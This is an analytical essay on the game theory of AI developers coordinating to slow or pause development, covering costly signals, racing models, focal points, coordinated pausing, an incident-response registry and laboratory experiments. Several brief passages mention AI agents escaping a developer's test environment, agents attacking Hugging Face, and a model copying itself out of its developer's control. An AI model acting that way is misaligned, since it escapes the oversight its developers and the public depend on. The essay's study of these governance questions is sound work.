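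A signal is not credible just because it is expensive. Suppose a developer in the running example tried to prove its good faith by giving a large sum to charity, and that its rival is trustworthy and believes it. A trustworthy developer would gain 2, because both would hold back and it would get 4 instead of the 2 it would get if both raced. An untrustworthy developer would gain 3, because it could race alone and get 5. The untrustworthy developer would therefore pay more to be believed, so any gift worth making for a trustworthy developer would also be worth making for an untrustworthy one.

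Restraint works better as a signal because the untrustworthy developer loses more by it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's two-round model of this, in which the parties choose whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and then choose again. The first round's payoffs are the second's multiplied by a number that sets how much the first round matters. If it matters too little, untrustworthy parties cooperate in it for a chance to exploit a rival later. If it matters too much, trustworthy parties are afraid to cooperate. Between these limits, only trustworthy parties cooperate in the first round, so each party's choice shows whether it is trustworthy.

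To find the limits in the running example, suppose two developers trust each other at 0.4, so they would race if they chose only once. They agree to a trial slowdown before the main one, and the trial's payoffs are *s* times as large as the main slowdown's. A developer that holds back in the trial expects a trustworthy rival to hold back in both stages. If it races in the trial, its rival will race in the main stage.

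For a trustworthy developer:

- holding back in the trial is worth 0.4(4*s* + 4) + 0.6(0 + 2) = 2.8 + 1.6*s*
- racing in the trial is worth 0.4(3*s* + 2) + 0.6(2*s* + 2) = 2 + 2.4*s*

It holds back if *s* is below 1. For an untrustworthy developer:

- holding back in the trial and racing afterwards is worth 0.4(4*s* + 5) + 0.6(0 + 2) = 3.2 + 1.6*s*
- racing in both stages is worth 0.4(5*s* + 2) + 0.6(2*s* + 2) = 2 + 3.2*s*

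An untrustworthy developer races in the trial if *s* is above 0.75, so the trial separates the two types if its stakes are between 75 and 100 per cent of those of the main slowdown. If the stakes grow in proportion to time and the main slowdown lasts 12 months, the trial has to last between 9 and 12 months. An untrustworthy developer would hold back throughout a shorter trial.

The range depends on trust. When trust is 0.5, the range is 1 to 2, so the stakes in the trial must be at least as high as those in the main slowdown. With more trust, an imitator is more likely to meet a trustworthy rival that it can exploit later, so it will accept a longer trial. Short pauses and other small gestures may therefore be weaker evidence of trustworthiness than developers hope, particularly when trust is moderate.

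Kydd concluded that a suitable range exists however little the parties trust each other. This is true for the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use, where both types gain equally from being trusted in the second round. In the running example, the untrustworthy type gains more, and the range disappears when trust falls below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. So whether very suspicious developers can reassure each other depends on how much an untrustworthy one could gain by deceiving its rivals.

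Rosenstock describes a similar dilemma for AI companies. They can send signals that require little of them without changing what they do, but signals that require a lot may leave them unable to compete. She also warns that a signal can stop being informative once companies know what others use it for. For example, if rivals treat an outside audit as proof of good faith, an untrustworthy company has a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

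### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played between 24 and 43 games each. The researchers paired them at random and gave each player the payoffs of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy type. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

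The signals worked as Kydd predicted. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a riskier act of cooperation.

But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes chose payoffs that favoured cooperation, so the model predicted that every trustworthy pair would cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Low initial trust made players less willing to send the signal that could have raised it. When trust began at one third, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at intermediate stakes.

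Students playing for a dollar a round are a poor guide to how a company's board would act, since a board has more time and better advice but also far more to lose. The students also could not talk to each other. Still, the experiment was an easy test of the model because the players knew the payoffs and the odds. Developers know neither, so it seems unwise to rely on a well-chosen signal to overcome serious distrust.

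### Two developers scaling towards disaster

In the games so far, developers choose once or twice. A real race goes on for years, and a developer can stop at any point and see whether its rivals follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race in *Racing to Ruin*. Two developers advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a developer that stops cannot restart. Each developer's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either continues, a disaster could permanently end both developers' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built, without that risk.

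A developer whose rival has stopped should continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month would permanently raise its profits by 3 per cent, continuing is worth a 2 per cent risk but not a 4 per cent risk.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each developer sees at once when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. They find a ceiling and a floor for how far the technology goes. The ceiling is the point at which a developer level with its rival would stop if it thought the rival was about to stop too. Neither developer goes past it in any equilibrium, because beyond that point a developer left racing alone would prefer to stop. If one stops at the ceiling, the other will see this and stop too. The first knows this, so it has no reason to go on.

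The floor is the point at which a monopolist would stop. The last developer to stop, whose rival is level or behind, has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. In one example, where better technology lowers production costs, the floor is 0.511 and the ceiling is 0.588 on the model's time scale. Stronger competition for market share can raise the ceiling, and higher risk lowers both.

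Perfect information therefore prevents an endless race, but it does not make development safe. The developers in the model weigh the risk only against their own profits, so if a disaster would also harm the public, the risk they accept at the floor may still be too high.

### When news travels slowly

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that when one developer stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until the rival finds out, the developer that stopped first falls behind, and the risk of disaster continues because the rival is still racing. A developer that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

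If news takes too long to arrive on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain if the developers follow it. Other equilibria remain in which both stop. If news travels fast enough, and some conditions on profits and risk hold, both developers stop in every equilibrium. They may still overshoot the ceiling, because each would rather stop second and gain a little ground. As the delay gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

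In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if developers take more than 15 units of time, on average, to detect that a rival has stopped. Disaster would end the race after 1 unit on average, so detection can be slow and still rule out racing forever. Slow detection is enough because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing forever. The example illustrates how the model works and is not an estimate of how quickly real developers would need to detect a rival's stop.

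### The rival that never stops

Finally, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that both developers are known to be rational. Each may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust now means the probability that the rival is rational. A rational developer only has to understand that a disaster would ruin it too, and need not be kind or public-spirited.

A rational developer has three alternatives to racing forever. It can stop first and hope that its rival is rational and hears the news soon. It can stop at a date when it expects any rational rival to stop too. Or it can keep racing past that date until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. Waiting for confirmation protects it against a crazy rival but adds some risk.

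The outcome depends on trust, and there are three zones. With an average delay of 2 units and the other values of the numerical example, their formulas put the boundaries at 8.7 and 17.4 per cent:

| Trust in the rival | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster strikes |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational developers stop at once, or both race until disaster strikes |
| Above 17.4% | Rational developers can stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

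In the low zone, a developer would rather wait for confirmation even if it expected every rational rival to stop on the agreed date. Since its rival would wait too, neither stops.

In the middle zone of trust, a developer will stop on a given date if it expects a rational rival to stop then too, but it won't stop first. The same two developers can therefore either stop immediately or keep racing until disaster, with no change in their trust or payoffs, depending on what each expects of the other. A public date that both believe in could move them from racing to stopping, possibly without any more trust.

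In the high zone, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival seems likely to hold out. This limits how often two rational developers can race forever. The limit is the square of the odds at the zone's lower boundary divided by the developers' actual odds. When trust is 50 per cent, the limit is 4.4 per cent.

These thresholds are much lower than the 2/3 of the running example, but they come from the same calculation. The odds a developer needs that its rival will stop equal what it loses by stopping alone, divided by what it gains by joining a rival that stops. In the running example, it loses 2 (from 2 to 0) and gains 1 (from 3 to 4), so it needs odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3. The thresholds are lower in Fudenberg and Koh's example because racing is almost hopeless, so a developer has little to lose by stopping alone.

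Faster news of a rival's decision can make it harder for developers to stop together in this model. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But developers also lose less by waiting for confirmation, so they are more tempted to let the other stop first. In the running example, the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 towards 4, and the trust needed to stop together rises with it.

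At trust of about 8.3 per cent, for example, immediate stopping is an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than 2.3 units. When the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Below 0.56 units, developers are willing to stop first. If trust is below about 4.7 per cent, no speed of monitoring helps. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where developers were relying on an agreed date. However, the low levels of trust at which this happens are specific to this example and may not apply to real companies.

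Stopping becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of trust than safety requires. One crazy developer is enough to bring on the disaster, even if every rational developer stops. At trust of 17.4 per cent, both developers are rational only 3 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance that neither is crazy, trust would have to be about 95 per cent.

Several results would change under other assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling would no longer hold if developers could resume after stopping. The threat of resuming could prolong a race or support an earlier stop. If the danger persisted after development stopped, a high but constant risk would give no one a reason to stop, because stopping would not remove it. Developers already facing a severe risk would have less to lose by continuing. Both changes matter for AI because developers can resume training after a pause, and a dangerous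 model can do harm after its developer stops improving it.

### Can a company be trustworthy?

All these models represent a developer as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences, but a company has executives, directors, investors and staff who may disagree about the value of racing alone. Rosenstock asks whether the sender of a signal in AI development is the organisation, individual developers or even the AI systems. The answer affects what rivals can infer from a costly signal. If a chief executive cancels a profitable release, investors bear much of the cost, while the chief executive may gain public praise. Rivals learn something about the chief executive's priorities, but less about what the investors will tolerate next time.

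Leaders can also come to trust each other personally. According to a review in E-International Relations, Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between states, once thought that a dramatic gesture could start the process but now emphasises face-to-face communication between leaders. That trust may not last once those leaders leave. Suppose A's trust in B is 0.8 today, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that new leaders or owners will turn B into a developer that races. A's trust falls to 0.72 after one year and 0.65 after two, which is below the threshold, even if B has done nothing wrong.

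Developers must trust one another's competence as well as their good will. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa, in *Trust*, define trust as including a belief that the other party is both able and willing to act in one's interest. OpenAI did not intend for AI agents to escape from its test environment in July 2026. A developer might likewise promise to stop a dangerous kind of training but fail to stop some of it. Costly signals help little here, because a developer can make a real sacrifice and still have poor control of its systems. Its rivals may also mistake an accident for bad faith and start racing in response.

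Together, even small doubts of these kinds can lead A to race. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure of each of four things: that B is willing to hold back, that B is able to, that B's leadership will not change for the worse, and that B trusts A enough. If the four are independent, A puts the probability that B will hold back at 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. This is just under the 2/3 that A needs to hold back itself, so A races.

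## Why must developers also know who will do what?

Suppose developers A and B trust each other completely, and each knows that the other does. A finds that a training method they both use is dangerous and tells B. They can still fail to stop together, because there is more than one sensible plan. They could both stop immediately, or both continue until an outside assessor confirms the finding. Either plan would suit them, but they have never discussed which to use.

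If A stops at once and B waits for the assessor, A sees B still training, decides that it was wrong about B and starts again. When the assessor confirms the danger, B sees A training and carries on too. A mismatch therefore ends in mutual racing, which is worth 2 to each of them:

| | B stops at once | B waits for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A waits for confirmation | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

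A is already certain that B means to hold back but doesn't know which of the two plans B has in mind, so more trust would not help. If each developer picks a plan at random, they match half the time and get 3 on average instead of 4.

A real pause raises at least four such questions: who declares the danger, who stops first, who checks the repair, and who decides when to restart. If each question has two acceptable answers, there are 16 possible plans, and two developers choosing at random would pick the same plan only one time in 16.

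### Focal points and conveners

People often do better than chance at this kind of problem. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would do just as well, but people expect others to think of the station. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

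In another of his informal tests, three people had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order without conferring. ABC was the choice of 9 of 12 people in the first position, 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. At those rates, three people would all choose ABC about 55 per cent of the time, whereas three random choices would match less than 3 per cent of the time. Two people choosing heads or tails would match only 58 per cent of the time, because about 70 per cent of people chose heads.

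A focal point depends on what people have in common. Each AI developer has its own safety policy with its own scale of danger, so a plan that seems obvious to people at one company may not occur to people at another.

A convener can solve the problem by announcing a plan to everyone at once. In the example above, the convener doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because once each developer expects the other to follow the plan, neither gains by departing from it. But the developers have to agree on who the convener is, since if two conveners announced different plans, neither developer would know which plan the other would follow.

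In September 2026 there was more than one candidate. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and have modelled it on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The White House published a separate accord.

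### Coordinated pausing

Developers can also settle roles before there is any danger to announce. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
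3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Developers resume only when the model reaches an agreed level of safety.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who does what:

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
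| Who runs the tests? | Developers or a third party | An auditor | The auditor | An auditor |
| Who tells the other developers? | Developers publish their results | The developer whose model failed | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who checks that they pause? | Only whistleblowers and the public | The other developers | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who decides on a restart? | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

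A mutual auditor is a single outside body that tests every participant's models. Alaga and Schuett thought this version came closest to being both useful and achievable, though they wanted a legal requirement eventually. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but having laboratories scrutinise each other was among the least popular ideas.

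The scheme doesn't settle how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar. Developers could also abuse it by dishonestly triggering a pause, either to hold rivals back when they are ahead or to catch up when they are behind. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits they expect.

By 2026, the discussion had moved from pausing development to pacing it. Amodei wants developers to allow enough time for safety work as they go along, rather than stop together whenever one model fails a test. According to Holland & Knight, his proposal would place outside evaluators such as METR inside developers. Alaga and Schuett had named METR, then called ARC Evals, as the only organisation able to act as mutual auditor at the time. When OpenAI paused some of its training after the July 2026 incident, it roughly followed step 2, but no agreement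 obliged its rivals to take step 3.

Antitrust law also remains an obstacle. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could reduce the antitrust risk by passing warnings through an auditor instead of talking directly. Three years later, Holland & Knight found that existing exemptions in US law only partly protect pacing agreements, and that developers may need new legislation.

### Who belongs to the group?

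Common knowledge is relative to a group, so a plan can be common knowledge among three companies while a fourth has never heard of it. The two groups that formed in September 2026 had different members. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned the standards authority, while those three plus Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord.

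The leading developers clearly belong in the group, because they have to stop. A company a few months behind could overtake them during a pause, so they will want it to stop too. But each new member makes it less certain that everyone will hold back. Suppose holding back pays only if all the others do it, and A is 95 per cent sure of each of them independently. With seven others, the probability that all of them hold back is 0.95⁷, or 70 per cent, which is above the 2/3 A needs. With eight others, it is 66 per cent, and A races. Leaving out the eighth helps only if its racing would do A no harm. Otherwise A faces the same danger from a company it knows less about.

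Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run them. They can stop training the next model but can't withdraw one they have already released. Alaga and Schuett therefore ask participants not to publish frontier models this way. An open-weight developer's role would be to wait for test results before releasing a model.

Foreign companies are harder to include. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that people exaggerated the risk of Chinese companies catching up during an American pause. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to limit China's access to chips, and Chinese companies to hold back for fear of their own government. That judgement depended on how far China lagged at the time. In September 2026, the Associated Press still listed global competition as an obstacle to a slowdown, along with the profit motive and resistance from President Trump.

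Some participants have a role in a pause without having to pause their own work. Cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power to a developer that keeps training. Governments could convene the developers or enforce an agreement. Both groups need to know when a pause begins. Developers also need to know that they know, because a threat to cut off computing power deters a developer only if it expects the provider to notice continued training.

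### What happens after the alarm?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have planned carefully to prevent disasters but have barely planned how to act together if prevention fails. Their safety policies define the danger signs that trigger stricter measures. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha cites versions of these policies from 2023 and 2025 and credits them with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

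A company's own staff know what to do when one of these triggers is met, but its rivals don't know what to expect next. If OpenAI announced that a model had reached Critical, its competitors would not know whether it expected them to stop, who would check its safeguards or how long it would wait for them. The policies also treat each hazard separately. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control without being able to improve itself, for example, and Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or procedure for that.

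Anthropic's only statement about how it would respond to other developers is that it may lower its required safeguards if one of them passes a danger threshold without such safeguards. Mengesha considers this the right kind of statement, because it is public and conditional, but notes that it only loosens a commitment. In the running example, rivals learn that Anthropic may race if they race, but not that it will hold back if they hold back.

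Mengesha's remedy is "note-exchange", in which developers show one another their if-then plans in advance, including the reasoning that leads from a warning to an action. Two companies that disagree widely about how likely a disaster is can still tell each other what they would do if a model escaped. In the example at the start of this section, a short note from A with the words "we stop at once" could have been enough.

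Three existing systems serve as models, each with a different coordination device:

- The International Health Regulations require governments to report health threats within a set time, which settles who raises the alarm and how fast.
- The International Nuclear Event Scale sorts accidents into standard classes, so that nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.
- US Sector Risk Management Agencies each take the lead for one part of the country's critical infrastructure and bring its owners and operators together.

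As Mengesha describes them, none of these specifies who has to stop. A plan for AI developers would have to do so, and under harder conditions. A nuclear accident is easy to recognise as one, but a failure involving AI may spread from computer security to biosafety and fit no single category.

Participants in the older systems also built up trust over decades of practice, and it usually takes a crisis to start such institutions. Mengesha argues that AI developers have to build theirs beforehand, because a crisis could be too severe and too fast for them to learn as they respond. They would have to act without the pressure that normally moves companies and governments. However, four months after Mengesha's paper came out, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the industry took this as a wake-up call, according to Holland & Knight. Developers may therefore be able to build these institutions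 after a warning but before a disaster.

### The Scenario Response Registry

To organise note-exchange, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. It would work as follows:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members draws up a library of scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file a plan for each scenario. The plan states what would trigger action, what the filer would do and what resources it has set aside. All plans follow the same format and carry a date.
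3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Participants that file good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if the trigger occurred and they failed to act. Without incentives like these, participants could file plans they don't intend to follow.

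Mengesha would let a wide audience see the scenarios but might restrict the plans to the authority and the relevant participants. If only the authority reads the plans, it can see that A will stop at once and that B will wait, but neither developer learns the other's plan until the authority shares it. To make the plans common knowledge, the authority would have to show each developer the other's plan and tell both that it had done so.

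Mengesha also lists ways the registry could fail. The panel could choose scenarios that are too narrow to cover unexpected crises, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Participants might think filing a plan makes them ready, or file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Companies could influence the panel to play down certain threats, and officials could influence it in order to expand their own powers.

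Companies also have reasons not to file. Vagueness gives them room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and they lose credibility if a trigger goes off too easily. Mengesha answers the objection that nobody could enforce the plans by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, and that even a few willing participants would benefit from knowing each other's plans. This is convincing where developers want to cooperate and only lack a common plan, but less so where some would gain by breaking their word, as happened in the experiments Mengesha cites.

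### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play a game about avoiding a catastrophe, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, paying 10 cents for each of the first ten and €1 for each of the rest. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but none were binding.

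When players knew that the danger point was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. If the other nine players in a group each gave 15 chips, the tenth could avoid a €15 loss by also giving 15, which cost €6. An equal share of 15 chips was an obvious focal point, and 56 per cent of the players gave exactly that number. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player gave far less than promised.

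Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. All ten groups that knew only that it would be between €10 and €20 avoided the catastrophe. But when the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided it, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. On average, they proposed giving about 166 chips but gave fewer than 80.

Uncertainty about the danger point turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has contributed 100 chips, each extra chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which saves each player 15 cents on average. The chip also pays each player 5 cents. It is therefore worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the player who spends €1 on it.

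*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a follow-up with five groups of games, tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. By the same arithmetic, it should fail when the range of possible danger points is wider than 15.8 chips.

| Danger point (chips) | Worth of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
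|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the range from 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and are not new confirmation.

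Mengesha cites the 2014 study as evidence that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The earlier experiment found this only for the location. Mengesha also blames uncertainty about what others will do, and infers that developers need to see one another's plans. But the players did see one another's pledges. They nearly always kept them when they knew where the threshold was, and mostly broke them when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Sharing plans alone would probably not have been enough for those groups to avoid the threshold.

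A bond could have changed the players' incentives. Suppose the danger point is between 100 and 200 and everyone else gives 20 chips. A player who gives only the ten cheap chips saves €10 and loses €2 on average, for a net gain of €8. If players had to put up more than €8 and lost it for giving fewer than 20 chips, they would do better to give all 20. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise recommend enforcement, and point to the trade restrictions that supported the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. For developers that disagree about where the danger begins, the bond may therefore be the most important part of Mengesha's registry.

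A vague warning can still increase cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper in the same field, reports that players cooperate more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none.

### Can students stand in for companies?

The small sums matter less than the other differences between the students and AI companies. The 15.8-chip limit depends on the ratio of the loss to the price of a chip, so it would stay the same if every amount were a million times larger. But the students were anonymous, had equal resources and played for money only once. Companies differ in size, and because they know one another and will meet again, they can punish a broken promise in ways the students couldn't.

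In other respects the game was easier than the real problem. Chips add up, so one player can give more to make up for another who gives less. In AI development, a single developer that races may be enough to cause a disaster. The students also knew the range of possible danger points and that each was equally likely. Cooperation partly survived when that range extended no more than about 3 per cent either side of its midpoint, but developers can't estimate the danger nearly that precisely. They may not even face a single danger point, because the risk could rise gradually as models improve.

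The experiments therefore give developers reason to doubt that exchanging plans would make them slow down before an uncertain danger. They are less relevant to incidents, because once a model has escaped, nobody has to guess whether it has crossed the danger threshold. The developers may then only need to know who stops, who calls whom and who checks the repair.

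## What does a shared history provide, and can an industry build one from nothing?

The students in the climate experiments played once, with strangers. Companies that have dealt with each other for years have a shared history, which is a record of past dealings that all of them know and use to predict one another. It serves four purposes:

1. It reveals types. A developer that held back when it could have gained by racing is more likely to be trustworthy.
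2. It sets a precedent. If there is more than one equilibrium, each party expects the others to do what they did last time.
3. It creates something to lose. A developer that races today may give up years of cooperation.
4. It provides practice. Companies that have paused together once already know who does what.

How much a record of cooperation reveals depends on how tempting it was to race. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that developer B is trustworthy. B then holds back in several rounds where a trustworthy developer would certainly hold back and an untrustworthy one would do so half the time. Each round doubles the odds that B is trustworthy, so A's estimate rises to 57 per cent after one round and 73 per cent after two, which is above the 2/3 that A needs. But if racing is so unattractive that an untrustworthy developer would hold back 90 per cent of the time,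 A needs 11 rounds to pass that threshold. An industry can therefore cooperate for a long time and learn little from it if its developers were never much tempted to race.

### Retaliation in a prisoner's dilemma

Developers who meet repeatedly may hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they face the earlier payoffs (4 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing, and 5 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races) and choose again every period, with no known end. Each holds back until the other races, and then races forever.

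Let *w* be the weight a developer puts on the next period, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth *w* now. The weight is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon end. Then:

- holding back forever is worth 4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + … = 4/(1 − *w*)
- racing now is worth 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*), because the rival races in every later period

Holding back is at least as good as racing when *w* is at least 1/3. At a weight of exactly 1/3, the 1 point a developer gains by racing now equals the weighted total of the 2 points it loses in every later period.

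Permanent retaliation is a harsh response to what may have been an accident. If both developers race for just one period after a breach and then return to restraint, *w* must be at least 1/2. Both calculations assume that a developer notices its rival racing within one period, and slower detection makes restraint harder to sustain.

The threat of retaliation makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A expects B to race in every period, A does best to race too. The developers now face an assurance game, in which each chooses between always racing and holding back until the other races. A should hold back if the probability that B will do so is above 2(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). This threshold is about 67 per cent when *w* is 1/2, as in the running example, and about 11 per cent when *w* is 0.9.

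In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) varied the payoffs and the number of players in repeated games. They found that a model based on this kind of doubt about other players predicted well when players would manage to cooperate without an explicit agreement. More players create more doubt. If *w* is 0.8, A needs 22 per cent confidence in a single rival. If it has four rivals and restraint is worthwhile only when all of them hold back, it needs 69 per cent confidence in each.

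### A last round or a final prize

Restraint based on retaliation breaks down if everyone knows which period will be the last. In that period, neither developer has any later cooperation to lose, so both race. Since they will race then anyway, they have nothing to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning leads them to race from the start. Economists call this backward induction. Kleit's *Predation in the Classroom* describes the same problem for a dominant company trying to scare off a series of new competitors. It would gain nothing by fighting the last one, so its threats against the earlier ones are not credible either.

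An uncertain end to the rivalry undermines restraint less than a known one. Suppose *w* would be 0.9 if the rivalry were sure to continue, but each year has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Then *w* falls to 0.72, still well above 1/3. It drops below 1/3 only if the yearly chance of ending exceeds 63 per cent. But if developers can foresee which year will be the last, they know restraint will fail that year, so they have no reason to show it the year before, and so on back to the present.

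If the final prize is large enough, the threat of retaliation can fail to deter a developer. Some developers may expect that whoever builds superintelligence first will never have to face its rivals' response. With a weight of 0.9, holding back forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40. If A could win a prize worth more than 40 and end the rivalry by racing alone for one year, it would do so whatever B threatened. A long record of cooperation would not protect B then, and might make B slower to notice that A was racing.

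These problems are specific to the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, both developers can hold back in the last period without any threat.

### Precedent in the laboratory

In an assurance game, precedent could help developers by showing them which equilibrium to expect. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied what happens when a group has no precedent. They put 14 to 16 students in a group and had each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Pay depended on the student's own effort and on the lowest effort in the group:

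- If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30.
- If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70.
- A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. The students could not talk, but they learned the group's lowest choice after every round.

All seven groups slid to the worst equilibrium. From the fourth round on, at least one student in every group chose 1. According to Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, 72 per cent of the students had reached 1 within ten rounds. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of similar experiments to show how much group size matters:

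| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest choice in round 5 was 7 | Lowest choice in round 5 was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Pairs did well only if they stayed together. Crawford reports that when students kept the same partner, 90 per cent of them reached 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

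A good precedent did not always last. Partway through the experiment, van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort for some of the large groups, so that a student who chose 7 risked nothing. By the fifth round, 96 per cent of the students were choosing 7. The researchers then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing 1. If a government temporarily paid developers to hold back, they might likewise return to racing when the payments stopped.

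Precedent had a much stronger effect in related experiments where pay depended on the group's median effort. Nearly all of these groups settled on their first-round median. One careless or selfish player could not spoil the result for everyone else, which was possible when pay depended on the lowest effort. Precedent may therefore help AI developers most with problems where it is enough for the majority to cooperate, such as adopting a common format for incident reports. It is a weaker safeguard if a single racing developer can cause a disaster.

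Company executives can also talk to each other, which the students could not do. Weber cites evidence that communication helps small groups, but large groups still find coordination difficult.

### Growing a group from two members

Weber tested whether a large group could succeed by starting small. He had two students play a version of the same game for several rounds and then added others, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine sessions, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everyone knew the newcomers had seen it. In three other sessions, newcomers saw no record. Five more groups started with all 12 players.

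The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups that started large. Of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the record, three still had a lowest choice of 7 when they reached full size, and two others stayed at 3 or higher for at least two rounds. Three had already fallen to 1 by full size, so starting small and showing newcomers the record did not always keep the lowest choice high. In the three groups whose newcomers did not see the record, the lowest choice was 1 by the time they had eight members, even though their first two players had reached 7.

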